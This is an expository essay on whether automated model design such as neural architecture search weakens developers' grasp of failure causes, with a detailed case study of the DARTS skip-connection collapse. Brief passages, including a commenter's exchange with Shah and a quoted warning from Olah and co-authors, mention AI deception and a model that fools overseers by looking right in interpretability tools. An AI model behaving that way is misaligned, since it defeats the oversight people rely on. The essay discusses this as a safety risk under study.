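# Does Automated Model Design Weaken Developers' Understanding of Why AI Systems Fail?

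## The argument, and what counts as a root cause

Automated design means using a program to choose a machine learning model's architecture, hyperparameters or training recipe. The program generates candidate designs, scores them and keeps the ones that score best. A neural network's architecture is its layers, the operations they perform and the connections between them. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training rather than learned from data, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. The training recipe consists of the data, loss function, optimizer, schedule and settings used in a training run. Neural architecture search (NAS) is automated design of the architecture. AutoML tools automate model selection, hyperparameter tuning and sometimes architecture search for users who may know little about any of the three.

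Some people worry that automated model design weakens developers' understanding of why their systems fail. A developer who gets a design from a search has a score for it, but not the reasons for each choice that someone designing by hand has at least some of the time. When the model later fails, the developer can run the search again, perhaps with the failure added to the test, and carry on once the score recovers, without anyone finding out why the model failed. The same thing may then happen again somewhere else.

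### The parts of a search

Every search of this kind has three parts. The search space is the set of candidate designs the program may consider. The search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. The evaluator is the test or formula that scores each candidate, and the scores guide the search.

Suppose a hospital group wants a network that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its engineers fix the outline at five layers in a row. The program picks one of four operations for each layer and one of three learning rates for training, so the search space holds 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 designs. Training all of them would take too much computing time, so the search method starts by training 100 designs chosen at random. Then, in each of ten rounds, it keeps the best 20, changes one choice in each, and trains the altered versions. The evaluator scores each network by its share of correct answers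 on 2,000 X-rays not used in training. After 300 training runs, which cover about a tenth of the space, the program prints five operations, one learning rate and a score of 93%.

In symbols, if $A$ is the search space and $S(a)$ is the score of design $a$, the program is looking for

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

and it usually settles for something close. A design outside $A$ cannot win, however good it is. A property that $S$ leaves out affects the outcome only by accident. If the evaluator just counts correct answers, the program will prefer the more accurate network even when that network misses pneumonia more often in women.

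The program also produces a log of 300 scored designs. An engineer could learn from it by comparing designs that differ in a single layer, though the search doesn't require this. Such a comparison is close to an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one design decision and holds the rest fixed to measure its effect.

### Where the argument comes from

Rohin Shah put the argument on record in August 2019, though he did not believe it. Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was being interviewed about why AI might turn out safe by default by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, his main reason is that AI will improve gradually. Systems will fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and researchers will learn from the small failures instead of making superficial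 fixes and redeploying. Shah expected several people to disagree that researchers would learn this way. He was unsure why their intuitions differed from his, but guessed that they would point to neural architecture search as a case of throwing compute at a problem and letting it "figure out a bunch of heuristics that seem to work".

His own example was fairness. Someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and much research on fairness followed. He conceded that companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and he thought this was the right decision for society because the benefits outweighed the harm.

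Both examples are only one line long, and neither settles much. The many papers on fairness show that researchers took an interest, but not that they found causes or that their fixes lasted. Shah seems to have seen this gap. He told the interviewers that historical case studies, or analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind, and he called the question an important crux between himself and others. Much of his optimism rested on it. In Bergal's (2019) summary of the conversation, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah gave an unusually high 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because development would be gradual and researchers would correct safety issues as they came up.

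The discussion under Bergal's post includes a sharper form of the objection. A commenter with the initials DF expected people to notice early cases of AI deception, but thought they could plausibly be wrong about whether they had fixed it. Shah answered that after a few failures they would at least know to expect more. DF replied that if a real fix takes much longer than a partial one, only one person in charge of a big team has to be wrong and deploy. Shah then pointed to the caution of institutions, since shareholders, governments, laws and colleagues all constrain such a person. They still disagreed about how likely the scenario was, though "maybe not by that much", in Shah's words. DF's condition matters here because easy search widens the gap between the time a partial fix takes and the time a real one takes.

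In November 2019, Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* summarised the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks). Olah wanted researchers to practise deliberate design, which means finding out why a model works and using that knowledge to improve it. He expected them to learn more about how their models fail in the process. He contrasted this with the usual practice of trying techniques to see which ones improve benchmark results, and with automated approaches such as neural architecture search. Hubinger also reports Olah's analogy with bridges. Someone who has only seen people make bridges by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge properly, they would notice when that analysis was missing.

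Olah himself was more specific in the comments. He wrote that most machine learning experiments give the researcher one or two bits of feedback at best, such as whether the loss (the number that measures the model's error) went up or down against a baseline, and that looking inside the model could give far more. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form together in one place, so a researcher who wanted the model to handle curvature better might try adding neurons there.

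He then acknowledged that while his team was working its way to that "maybe", someone else had added many layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results. In another comment he called neural architecture search a formidable competitor to principled design. The best success he could name for the principled approach was work on checkerboard artifacts, the chequered patterns that some image-generating networks leave in their output. He found it striking that the gain was less about a traditional benchmark than about getting models to do what people intend. This example fits the argument well, because if understanding mostly helps with things the benchmark doesn't measure, it is of no use to a search guided by that benchmark.

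*Search versus design* (Alex Flint, 2020) gives the most general treatment of the argument. Flint describes human design as a loop with two phases. In construction, people put materials together until something works. In factorization, they rearrange what they have built into parts, each with a simple and accurate story, such as "this function finds the minimum of whatever you give it". He describes search as construction without factorization. It repeatedly builds and evaluates candidates, which does not require the stories. Most of the things one could build are hard to understand inside, which Flint illustrates by asking the reader to imagine stepping through every valid Python program. A process that does not select for comprehensible results will therefore hardly ever produce one.

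Flint illustrates the drawback with a network trained to sort lists of integers. The network passes every test, but the tests only cover lists up to some length, and he would not stake lives on what it does with longer ones. To trust it, he would want to take it apart and understand it piece by piece.

His essay mostly uses "search" to mean ordinary training, in which an optimizer adjusts weights. By that standard, even a network with an entirely hand-made architecture is a product of search. Automated design adds a second search, over decisions that people used to make, and can take away whatever reasons they had for those decisions.

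### Root causes and symptom fixes

Everyone in these exchanges distinguishes between fixing a problem and hacking around it, but no one defines the difference. We can use the hospital case to define it.

Suppose the network that scored 93% is used at a second hospital and gets only 70% of the X-rays right. Nobody knows it yet, but the cause is a small letter in the corner of some images. At the first hospital, staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to move, and that machine prints the letter. The letter is therefore correlated with pneumonia, and the network learned to rely on it.

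The engineers add X-rays from the second hospital to the training data and to the evaluator, then run the search again. The new winning network scores 92% at both hospitals. But the second hospital also has a portable machine with its own mark, and the network relies on both marks. It fails at a third hospital just as the first network did at the second.

The engineers have made a symptom fix, which is a change that removes the observed failure but leaves its root cause in place. They made it through repeated search, which means responding to a failure by running the search again without diagnosing the cause, whether or not they also change the evaluator.

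A root cause is a factor that someone has shown by intervention to have produced a failure, with an explanation of how it did so, and whose removal also prevents similar failures. Here an engineer could paint over the letter to see whether the network's answers change, and paste it onto X-rays of healthy people to see whether the network now reports pneumonia. If both happen, the letter produced the failure, and the portable machine explains how. She can then blank out the corners of all the training images, retrain the same architecture, and test it at the third hospital.

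The demand for an intervention may look fussy, but a plausible account is easy to come by and often wrong. Flint gives a small example from his own work. He was writing a script that created projects on Google's cloud service, and one call kept coming back with the error "403 Forbidden". By convention that code signals a permissions problem, so he spent some time changing how his script logged in. Eventually he tried the call with the names of projects that existed and of projects that did not, and found that the service returned the same error for any project that did not exist. His first theory was perfectly reasonable. It just didn't survive contact with an experiment. (A symptom fix was available as well: he could have told the script to ignore the error, and it would then have ignored real permissions problems too.)

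### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Shah attributed a sentence of it to unnamed opponents, Hubinger and Olah were making a case for interpretability, and Flint was writing about machine learning as a whole. Reconstructed from what they did write, it needs four premises:

1. More and more of model design comes from search.
2. A search returns a design and a score, and no reason why the design works.
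3. When searching is cheap, developers who meet a failure search again instead of diagnosing it.
4. Repeated search tends to produce symptom fixes.

If all four hold, developers will increasingly ship models whose failures they have suppressed without understanding, and those failures will return when conditions change.

The first premise is a forecast, and it looks more likely to hold than it did in 2019, now that AI agents search over whole training recipes. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a related, broader claim that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work.

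The second claim is close to true by construction, but it invites a questionable comparison with manual design. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes ordinary machine learning researchers as working by trial and error, and Olah's one or two bits of feedback were about experiments that people run. A student who tries twelve tweaks in a week and keeps the best has also run a search, though a small, slow one. Automation can only take away understanding that developers already had, and by Olah's account they may not have had much. So if nobody can explain a design found by automated search, that is weak evidence for the argument unless people who design comparable models by hand can explain theirs.

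The third premise is that developers will be tempted to run another search instead of diagnosing a failure. A diagnosis takes a skilled person an unknown amount of time and may not find the cause, whereas another search takes machine time and nearly always returns something. Careful developers can be tempted too. The first benefit of interpretability on Olah's list, in Hubinger's post, is that developers can inspect a model before deployment and, if it has learned something dangerous, throw it out and try again. That is repeated search with a better evaluator, unless someone also uses the findings to change how they build the next model. Studies of developers are needed to establish whether they behave this way.

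The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the reasoning for that premise is based on counting. Suppose that 60 of the 3,072 designs pass the new test at both hospitals, but only 6 of those have stopped relying on corner marks. The score doesn't distinguish the 6 from the other 54, so a search that picks one of the 60 at random returns a symptom fix nine times out of ten. It might even be that none of the 60 has stopped relying on the marks. The program can choose operations and learning rates, but the marks are in the images, and perhaps no arrangement of layers would stop the network from relying on them. In that case, every design that passes is a symptom fix, and further searching won't help.

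The same arithmetic shows how the premise could fail. If the evaluator also included X-rays from twenty hospitals, most of them without marks, many of the 54 designs would stop passing. With a wide enough test, most of the designs that still passed would be ones that don't rely on the marks, and repeated search would have removed the cause without anybody learning what it was. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues more generally that so long as people can see problems and iterate on them, they can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for failures that the evaluator does not show, and weakest for failures that anyone can measure easily and in many settings.

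### Two replies

Defenders of automated design can answer that the evaluator need not stop at accuracy. It can include a safety objective, meaning a measured safety property, such as fairness or honesty, that the evaluator rewards or requires. The hospital could replace its score with

$$S(a) = \text{accuracy}(a) - \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(a)$$

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the hospital will give up to close it. Or it could reject every design whose gap exceeds two percentage points. The search then works for safety with the same energy it used to spend on accuracy alone, and it may find designs that no person would have thought of.

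This reply is reasonable, but it works only if someone already knows which property matters and can measure it. The engineers who had never heard of corner marks could not have written an objective about them. The measure may also be flawed. An evaluator that rewards the appearance of safety selects for actual safety only to the extent that the two go together. Olah and his co-authors once suggested that people might use interpretability tools during training to give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers. In a passage that Hubinger quotes, they warn that this could produce a model that fools them by merely looking right in their interface.

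The other reply is that programs can do the diagnosing too. This is plainly true for the simplest kind of diagnosis. To ablate the winning X-ray network completely, a program would swap each of the five operations for each of its three alternatives and try the two other learning rates. That would take 17 training runs, far fewer than the 300 used in the search.

But those 17 runs cover only the decisions in the search space, which did not include the corner mark. A person or program has to think of it before a run can test it. Flint wanted a more ambitious kind of automation, in which programs would produce designs together with simple and accurate stories about them, and in 2020 he wrote that nobody knew how to do that. AI agents that can propose a hypothesis and run the experiment have since made the idea much less speculative.

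The explanations also have to be true. Flint reviewed work in which Wu and colleagues trained medical networks so that a decision tree, which a doctor can read, would approximate their answers. The tree agreed with the network on about 85–90% of test cases. On the rest it gave the opposite answer, and those are the cases where a doctor would most want an explanation. The tree also didn't describe how the network worked inside, because it imitated only the outputs. An automated diagnosis, like a human one, has to be tested by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the failure changes. If a program finds the cause, repairs the model and files a report that no one reads, the failure may well be fixed permanently, but the developers will understand no more than before.

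### Two kinds of understanding

"Understanding" has had two meanings so far, which Steven Byrnes distinguished in a comment on Hubinger's post. One is understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model, that is, what it has learned and how it computes its answers. The other is understanding why a particular architecture, learning algorithm and set of hyperparameters is a good choice for a given task. Byrnes thought that the first is great for safety, and that the second helps capabilities a lot but safety not much. Neural architecture search concerns only design choices, so he thought it was not the most relevant thing to bring up.

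If he is right, the argument is much weaker. Automated design leaves developers without reasons for their design choices, but it produces an ordinary trained network, which they can examine with the same tools they would use on any other.

Byrnes also doubted the first premise. He expected the field to make progress on design choices by default, until researchers who know why an architecture works outcompete those who search for architectures that work. Olah was less sure. He had just described how random tweaks beat his team's careful study of InceptionV1.

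Olah replied to this distinction that many people expect understanding of trained models to drive understanding of design choices. His example was the curvature neurons, where looking inside one trained model had suggested a change to the design of the next. He had also interviewed researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted it to give them actionable steps for improving their models. The two kinds of understanding are therefore separate in principle, but he expected one to inform the other.

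Byrnes probably draws the line between safety and capabilities in the wrong place for finding root causes. The corner mark is something one trained network learned, and an engineer can find it without a theory of why five layers work better than four. Other failures come from the design procedure. For example, if an evaluator systematically favours a bad kind of network, inspecting each winner will show what is wrong with that network but not why the search keeps picking that kind. Finding that cause requires understanding both the design choice and the process that made it. Which kind of understanding developers need depends on where the cause lies, so they can't know in advance.

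### Three questions for every case

Shah asked for case studies, and a fair test of the argument puts the same three questions to each one.

The answer to "What failed?" has to name a behaviour and a measurement, as in "accuracy fell from 93% to 70% at the second hospital". Without both, developers cannot tell whether a later failure is the same one.

A cause has been shown by intervention if someone changed one factor, held the others fixed, and saw the failure appear or disappear. Discussion of what probably went wrong does not count, even when it sounds sensible.

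One way to check a fix is to see whether it holds on held-out tests, which are tests the search never used to choose among candidates. The third hospital's X-rays qualify only until someone uses them to choose a candidate, after which the engineers need X-rays from a fourth hospital. The best held-out tests also differ in kind from the test that exposed the failure, because a fix that treats only a symptom can easily pass more tests of the same kind.

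The second and third answers can differ, and each combination affects the argument differently. If nobody found a cause and the fix failed on held-out tests, the case supports the argument. If nobody found a cause but the fix held, developers did lose understanding, but the loss has not yet harmed them, which casts doubt on premise 4. If a person or a program showed the cause and the fix then held, the case counts against premise 3. Researchers may also demonstrate a cause convincingly and remove it, only for the failure to return, usually because it had a second cause.

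## Differentiable architecture search and its collapse into skip connections

The first case is a search method that often returned bad networks, and researchers spent several years disagreeing about why. *DARTS: Differentiable Architecture Search* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) proposed a way to search for architectures with far less computation. Two earlier methods had taken 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day) to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. DARTS took a few. Many groups adopted it, and some soon reported that it did no better than random search.

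### How DARTS works

DARTS designs a small building block called a cell and stacks copies of it to form the network. A cell contains nodes, which hold intermediate versions of the image, and edges, which carry data from one node to a later one. Each edge needs an operation, and for image classification Liu and colleagues offered eight: four kinds of convolution (a layer that slides learned filters across the image), two kinds of pooling (which replaces each point with the maximum or average of its neighbourhood), one operation that passes its input on unchanged, and one that outputs zero, which is equivalent to no connection. A cell has 14 edges, so there are 8¹⁴, or more than four trillion, ways to assign the operations.

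Instead of trying these one at a time, DARTS puts all eight operations on every edge and mixes their outputs. If the input to an edge is $x$, its output is

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o \, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}$$

Each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, and the formula on the right, called a softmax, turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. Suppose an edge has only two candidates, a convolution with $\alpha = 1$ and an unchanged copy of the input with $\alpha = 0$. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. If the copy's $\alpha$ rises to 2, the convolution's share drops to 0.27 even though its own $\alpha$ hasn't changed.

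Because the shares vary smoothly, the program can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's weights. It splits the images into a training set and a validation set. It uses the training set to adjust the weights $w$ and the validation set to adjust the architecture parameters $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\alpha} L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

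Here $L$ is the loss, and $w^*(\alpha)$ is the best set of weights for a given mixture. Finding these weights exactly would require training the network to completion after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead takes one training step and treats the resulting weights as fully trained. In each round, the program first changes $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss that the network would have after one more training step, then takes a training step on the weights.

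At the end, the program turns the mixture back into an ordinary network. For each node, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares $p_o$ and deletes the rest. The developers then throw away the weights, build a larger network from the finished cell and train it from scratch. Liu and colleagues reached a test error of 2.76% this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That was close to the best result from evolutionary search, which had used about a thousand times as much computing.

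This search uses the validation loss of the mixture as its evaluator. It never scores the network it returns, although Liu and colleagues ran it four times and kept the best of the four cells after a short training run. The method therefore assumes that the operation with the largest share in the mixture will also be the best one once the others are removed. The shares are often too close to show clearly which operation is best. On one edge in a later experiment, the three largest were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170.

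### The collapse

A skip connection is an operation that passes its input on unchanged. In ResNet, a well-known network designed by hand, skip connections run alongside convolutions, and the network adds their outputs. This makes deep networks much easier to train, because the convolutions only have to learn a correction to their input. But a skip connection has no weights, so it can't learn anything. If an edge has only a skip connection, the network effectively has one layer fewer.

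DARTS tends to fill its cells with skip connections. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found on three image datasets that the longer the search ran, the more skip connections it chose and the worse the resulting networks became. The paper called this the collapse of DARTS. After a search on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images, the final network misclassified 46.1% of the test images, compared with 30.4% for a network built from a cell that DARTS had found on CIFAR-10.

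*Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reported the same problem on the much larger ImageNet dataset. DARTS chose skip connections for 11 of the 19 layers, and the resulting network reached 66.4% accuracy. The paper's own version of the method reached 75.6%, although the comparison somewhat favors it because it could keep two operations in a layer, while DARTS kept only one.

The failure was easiest to study in four small search spaces, S1 to S4, introduced in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019). In S2, each edge could have only a convolution or a skip connection. In S4, it could have only a convolution or random noise, which discards the input. Although no designer would choose the noise, DARTS chose it for five of the eight operations in a cell.

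Another of their spaces, S5, contained 81 networks. Zela and colleagues trained all of them, so they knew which was best. DARTS got close to it, but after about 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, its choices became worse. The mixture's validation error had levelled off, so a developer who watched only that error would not have noticed the decline.

Rerunning DARTS did not reliably fix the problem. Zela and colleagues ran it four times in each of the search spaces S1 to S4 and kept the network that did best in a short validation run. On CIFAR-10, the network kept in S1 had an error of 3.84%, compared with an average of 4.66% in a separate set of single runs. In S4, the kept network had an error of 7.20%, while the single runs averaged 6.95%. They repeated the comparison on two other image datasets, and random search beat DARTS in nine of the 12 combinations of search space and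 dataset.

### The rival diagnoses

Liang and colleagues blamed overfitting: the mixture learned its training images too closely. It classified 99% of the training images correctly but only 88% of the validation images on CIFAR-10, and 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. They argued that the early cells in an overfitted mixture extract better features than the late cells, so the network does best when the late cells just pass those features along. When they let the cells differ, the early ones kept their convolutions while the late ones filled up with skip connections. DARTS makes the cells share a design, which would spread the skip connections through the whole network.

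DARTS+ fixed the collapse into skip connections by stopping the search as soon as a cell contained two of them. The limit of two came from P-DARTS, an earlier variant whose developers removed surplus skip connections by hand after the search. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rule stopped the search at about epoch 10 and reduced the error from 46.1% to 28.3%.

The rule clearly works, but the diagnosis is less certain. The gap between training and validation accuracy is only correlated with the collapse, and Liang and colleagues' proof covers a toy network with two layers. They also found that changing the learning rate, the split between training and validation images, or the amount of dropout (switching off random parts of the network) on skip connections only delayed the collapse. In two other search spaces, where skip connections were not among the candidates, long searches still returned worse networks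 than shorter ones.

Chu and colleagues thought that skip connections had an unfair advantage because of two conditions that had to occur together. First, during the search, a skip connection sits next to convolutions on the same edge, as in ResNet, and makes the mixture easier to train, so its share rises. Second, the shares must add up to 1, so the convolutions' shares fall as the skip connection's rises. When the search ends, the program keeps the skip connection and deletes the convolutions that made it useful.

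They tested this by removing each factor in turn. To remove the competition, they replaced the softmax with a separate switch for every operation, so that one could rise without pushing the others down. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.76% to 97.33%. It reached about 97.4% when they added a loss term that pushed each switch towards fully on or fully off. Adding the same term to ordinary DARTS left accuracy at 96.77%, so most of the gain came from the switches. To remove the advantage, they took skip connections out of the search space. No other operation dominated, and accuracy was 96.88%. Adding random noise to the skip connections' $\alpha$ values gave 97.12%.

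These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. But S4 contains no skip connections, so their unfair advantage can't explain why DARTS chose random noise there.

Chu and colleagues also tested the two-skip rule without a search. They picked cells at random, allowing no more than two skip connections in each, and the cells' average accuracy was 97.01%, which is better than DARTS. When a search uses such a rule, much of its improvement may therefore come from the rule rather than the search.

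Zela and colleagues looked at how the validation loss changes with the $\alpha$ values. Near a sharp minimum, a change in $\alpha$ can raise the loss much more than the same change would near a flat one. DARTS makes a large change at the end of the search, when it replaces a mixture of operations with a single one. If the search has ended at a sharp minimum, that change can ruin the network.

They measured the curvature in the steepest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 networks from S1, this curvature had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. Mixtures with low curvature never lost much accuracy in the final step.

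This suggested stopping the search when the curvature rises quickly, which reduced the average CIFAR-10 error in S4 from 6.95% to 4.17%. Stronger regularization during the search, which discourages overfitting by penalising large weights or hiding parts of the images, also reduced both the curvature and the test error. Regularization had a similar effect in networks that estimate depth from pairs of images. The strongest distortion of the training images raised the mixture's validation error from 4.49 to 7.45 but lowered the final network's test error from 3.83 to 2.33.

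But regularization reduces overfitting as well as curvature, so the same experiment could also support Liang and colleagues' explanation. Zela and colleagues recommend RobustDARTS, which runs the search four times with different amounts of regularization and keeps the best network. A developer can use it without having heard of curvature, although its designers had studied the failure before choosing what to vary.

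Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, gave a mathematical reason for the skip connections' rise. For a simplified mixture, they proved that each training step multiplies the loss by at most $1 - \eta\lambda/4$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and

$$\lambda \propto \sum_{s} \left(p^{\text{conv}}_{s \to \text{end}}\right)^2 \prod_{t<s} \left(p^{\text{skip}}_{t \to s}\right)^2$$

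The larger $\lambda$ is, the faster the loss is guaranteed to fall. The formula includes convolution shares only for edges into the last node. For all other edges, it uses the shares of the skip connections, which multiply one another. If a path has two skip connections and both their shares double, its term in the sum becomes 16 times as large.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether skip connections speed up learning by building cells entirely from convolutions and replacing 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the convolutions with skip connections. The cells with more skip connections learned faster. This would explain why DARTS selects skip connections, because it evaluates a change to $\alpha$ after a single training step. Designs that learn quickly look good at that point, even if they would not be the most accurate after full training.

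Their theory also implies that the separate switches of Chu and colleagues are not enough. With no other constraint, most operations would grow, since almost any addition lowers the loss. Even if the search pruned the surplus and skip connections lost their advantage, it would still favour shallow cells, in which the nodes connect straight to the inputs, because those learn faster than deep ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalised skip connections more than other operations and added a reward for depth. This gave an error of 2.32% on CIFAR-10.

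### What an operation's weight measures

According to both Chu and Zhou, a skip connection is a candidate for the final network and also helps to train the mixture during the search. Either role can raise its $\alpha$, but the final step of DARTS treats a high $\alpha$ purely as evidence that the skip connection is the better candidate.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested that final step in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. For each of the two operations on every edge, they took a trained mixture from S2, fixed the edge to that operation, trained the rest until it converged and measured the accuracy. DARTS had given the skip connection the larger $\alpha$ on 12 of the 14 edges, but the convolution was the better choice on half of them.

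They also explained why a good mixture would give skip connections high weights. In ResNet, successive layers refine a shared estimate instead of each computing something new, so swapping two layers does limited damage. In their test, swapping layers reduced ResNet's accuracy from 93.9% to 83.2%, while the accuracy of VGG, an older network without skip connections, fell from 92.7% to 9.8%. Swapping edges in a DARTS mixture reduced its accuracy from 88.4% to 81.1%, a drop much closer to ResNet's than to VGG's.

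Suppose, then, that every edge estimates the same ideal output $m^*$, and that an edge mixes its input $x$, which is what a skip connection passes on, with the output $o(x)$ of one convolution. Wang and colleagues proved that the most accurate mixture has

$$\alpha_{\text{conv}} \propto \text{Var}(x - m^*), \qquad \alpha_{\text{skip}} \propto \text{Var}(o(x) - m^*)$$

Each operation's weight grows with the other's error. In a well-trained mixture, $x$ comes from earlier edges that have already combined several operations, so it is closer to $m^*$ than a single convolution's output is. The skip connection should therefore have the higher weight, and its lead should widen as the mixture improves. Wang and colleagues found that the lead did widen. On this account, $\alpha$ rises for skip connections when the search is working correctly, but this doesn't mean that the edge can do without its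 convolution.

The proposed remedy is an ablation on each edge. The program removes one operation from the trained mixture, measures how far validation accuracy falls, puts the operation back and tries the next. It keeps the operation whose removal lowered accuracy the most, trains the mixture for a few more epochs and moves to another edge.

Because the search stayed the same, any improvement had to come from the new final step. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 4.85% to 2.79% in S2 and from 7.20% to 2.64% in S4, where the program now chose convolutions over noise. A control experiment kept the extra training between edges but still chose operations by their $\alpha$. Its error in the original DARTS space was 2.85%, compared with 3.00% for ordinary DARTS and 2.61% for the full remedy. The extra training therefore explains some of the gain in that space, but less than half.

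On NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small networks with recorded accuracies, DARTS returned networks with a 45.7% error, and the new final step reduced this to 11.89%. Wang and colleagues then stopped learning $\alpha$ and gave every operation an equal share throughout the search, and the error fell to 6.20%. So learning $\alpha$ had also damaged the mixture in that search space.

### How much there was to gain

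All these groups tested their fixes partly on CIFAR-10 in the original DARTS space, where search could improve accuracy very little. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random networks from the same search spaces, trained in the same way. Across five image datasets, the searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of 40 comparisons. The largest gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while the choice of training protocol (such as longer training or more ways of altering the images) made a difference of over 3 points. They also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, whose accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56% and averaged 97.03%. Researchers had been crediting search algorithms with gains that came largely from better training and from search spaces that experts had filled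 with good designs. Yang and colleagues attributed part of the confusion to how few papers had run ablations to measure what each component contributed.

This affects how strongly the evidence supports each diagnosis. The difference between 96.76% and 97.33% in the experiment with separate switches is meaningful for CIFAR-10, but well within the range seen among random networks. Changing only the training seed moved accuracy by 0.13 points on average. The large differences in S2, S4 and NAS-Bench-201 are much harder to explain by luck or a better training recipe.

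### Which fixes treated a cause

The two-skip rule limits the number of skip connections without changing why they gain weight, and it doesn't apply to S4, which has none. Stopping the search when curvature rises is more general, but it also responds to a warning sign and leaves the process that produces it unchanged. The other fixes change something that an experiment has linked to the failure, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

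| Source | Fix | What it acts on | Tests beyond the original DARTS search space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Stop at two skip connections | The symptom | Helped in two spaces, but only with a different stopping rule |
| Chu and colleagues | A separate switch for each operation | Competition under the softmax, shown by intervention | Helped in one larger space, on ImageNet |
| Zela and colleagues | Stop when curvature rises | A warning sign | Helped in S1 to S4 |
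| Zela and colleagues | Stronger regularization | Overfitting, curvature or both | Helped in most tests in S1 to S4, and in depth estimation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Penalise skip connections and reward depth | The advantage of fast learners, shown by proof and experiment | No other search space tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Choose operations by ablation | The final choice, shown by intervention | Helped in S1 to S4 and NAS-Bench-201 |

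Liang and colleagues use a different rule, which stops the search once the ranking of the learnable operations has stayed the same for several epochs, so there is no need to count skip connections.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a root cause in the sense used here. They changed one step and the failure largely disappeared, even when the bad operation was noise instead of a skip connection. The change reduced the error in all 12 combinations of search space and image dataset from the study by Zela and colleagues. But the experiment with equal shares points to a second cause in how DARTS trains the mixture, which is also where the explanations from Chu and Zhou fit. These explanations are compatible with Wang's. Skip connections gain weight because they help the mixture learn, and DARTS then wrongly treats that weight as a measure of their value.

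The fix that treated only the symptom still had some use, since it took less compute than DARTS itself and kept the search from failing on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone who only needed a decent image classifier could have used it without ever learning what was wrong.

### What happened afterwards

Researchers kept looking for remedies after this diagnosis. *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS* (2021) accepted that the learned weights indicate little about an operation's importance and looked for another measure. *Delve into the Performance Degradation of Differentiable Architecture Search* (2021) traced poor results on NAS-Bench-201 to a bias in how the search selects operations, and proposed another early-stopping rule. Four years after DARTS appeared, *Λ-DARTS* (2022) tried to mitigate the collapse by making the cells' choices of operation more consistent with one another.

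Most of this is now history, but DARTS remains the standard example of differentiable search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses it to explain the field, and describes the last step as keeping the operation with the highest weight on each edge. Wang and colleagues had found that step at fault five years earlier. It is unclear how many developers still design networks this way, and the use of DARTS as a teaching example is not evidence that it is widely used in practice.

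This case supports premise 4 of the argument about automated design, that repeated search tends to produce symptom fixes, because the evaluator didn't detect the failure and further runs with the same evaluator often failed too. But it counts against any strong version of premise 3, that developers will search again instead of diagnosing. Several groups looked for the cause, tested one another's explanations and made progress. Their findings also went back into the search, since the best remedy is an ablation that a program runs automatically.

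However, these experiments were designed to find out why DARTS picks bad architectures, not why a particular trained network misclassifies a particular kind of photograph. Under Byrnes's distinction, this was understanding of design choices, the kind he thought mattered less for safety.

These researchers were also unusually well placed to diagnose the failure. Many worked in industry, as Liang's co-authors were mostly at Huawei, Chu's mostly at Xiaomi and all of Zhou's at Salesforce. But they were writing research papers about a public method that failed on public data, and a convincing explanation was publishable in itself. None of them had a failing product in customers' hands. A team that did could have added the two-skip rule in an afternoon, seen the accuracy recover and moved on without looking for the cause.

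## Repairing networks with known faults by search

Researchers needed years to explain why DARTS failed, partly because nobody knew the cause in advance. A network with a known fault makes a cleaner test. Researchers can take a network that performs badly because of a documented mistake, run a search to improve it, and compare the search's changes with the mistake.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, used search to try to repair 30 networks with known faults. They wanted to know what a developer should change when a new model performs poorly, but their results also show whether a search that fixes a failure has found its cause.

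### The faults and the tools

Nine of the 30 faults are real mistakes that programmers asked about on Stack Overflow. Kim and colleagues started from an existing collection of 58 faulty models and discarded any whose failure they couldn't reproduce or whose published fix made no statistically significant difference.

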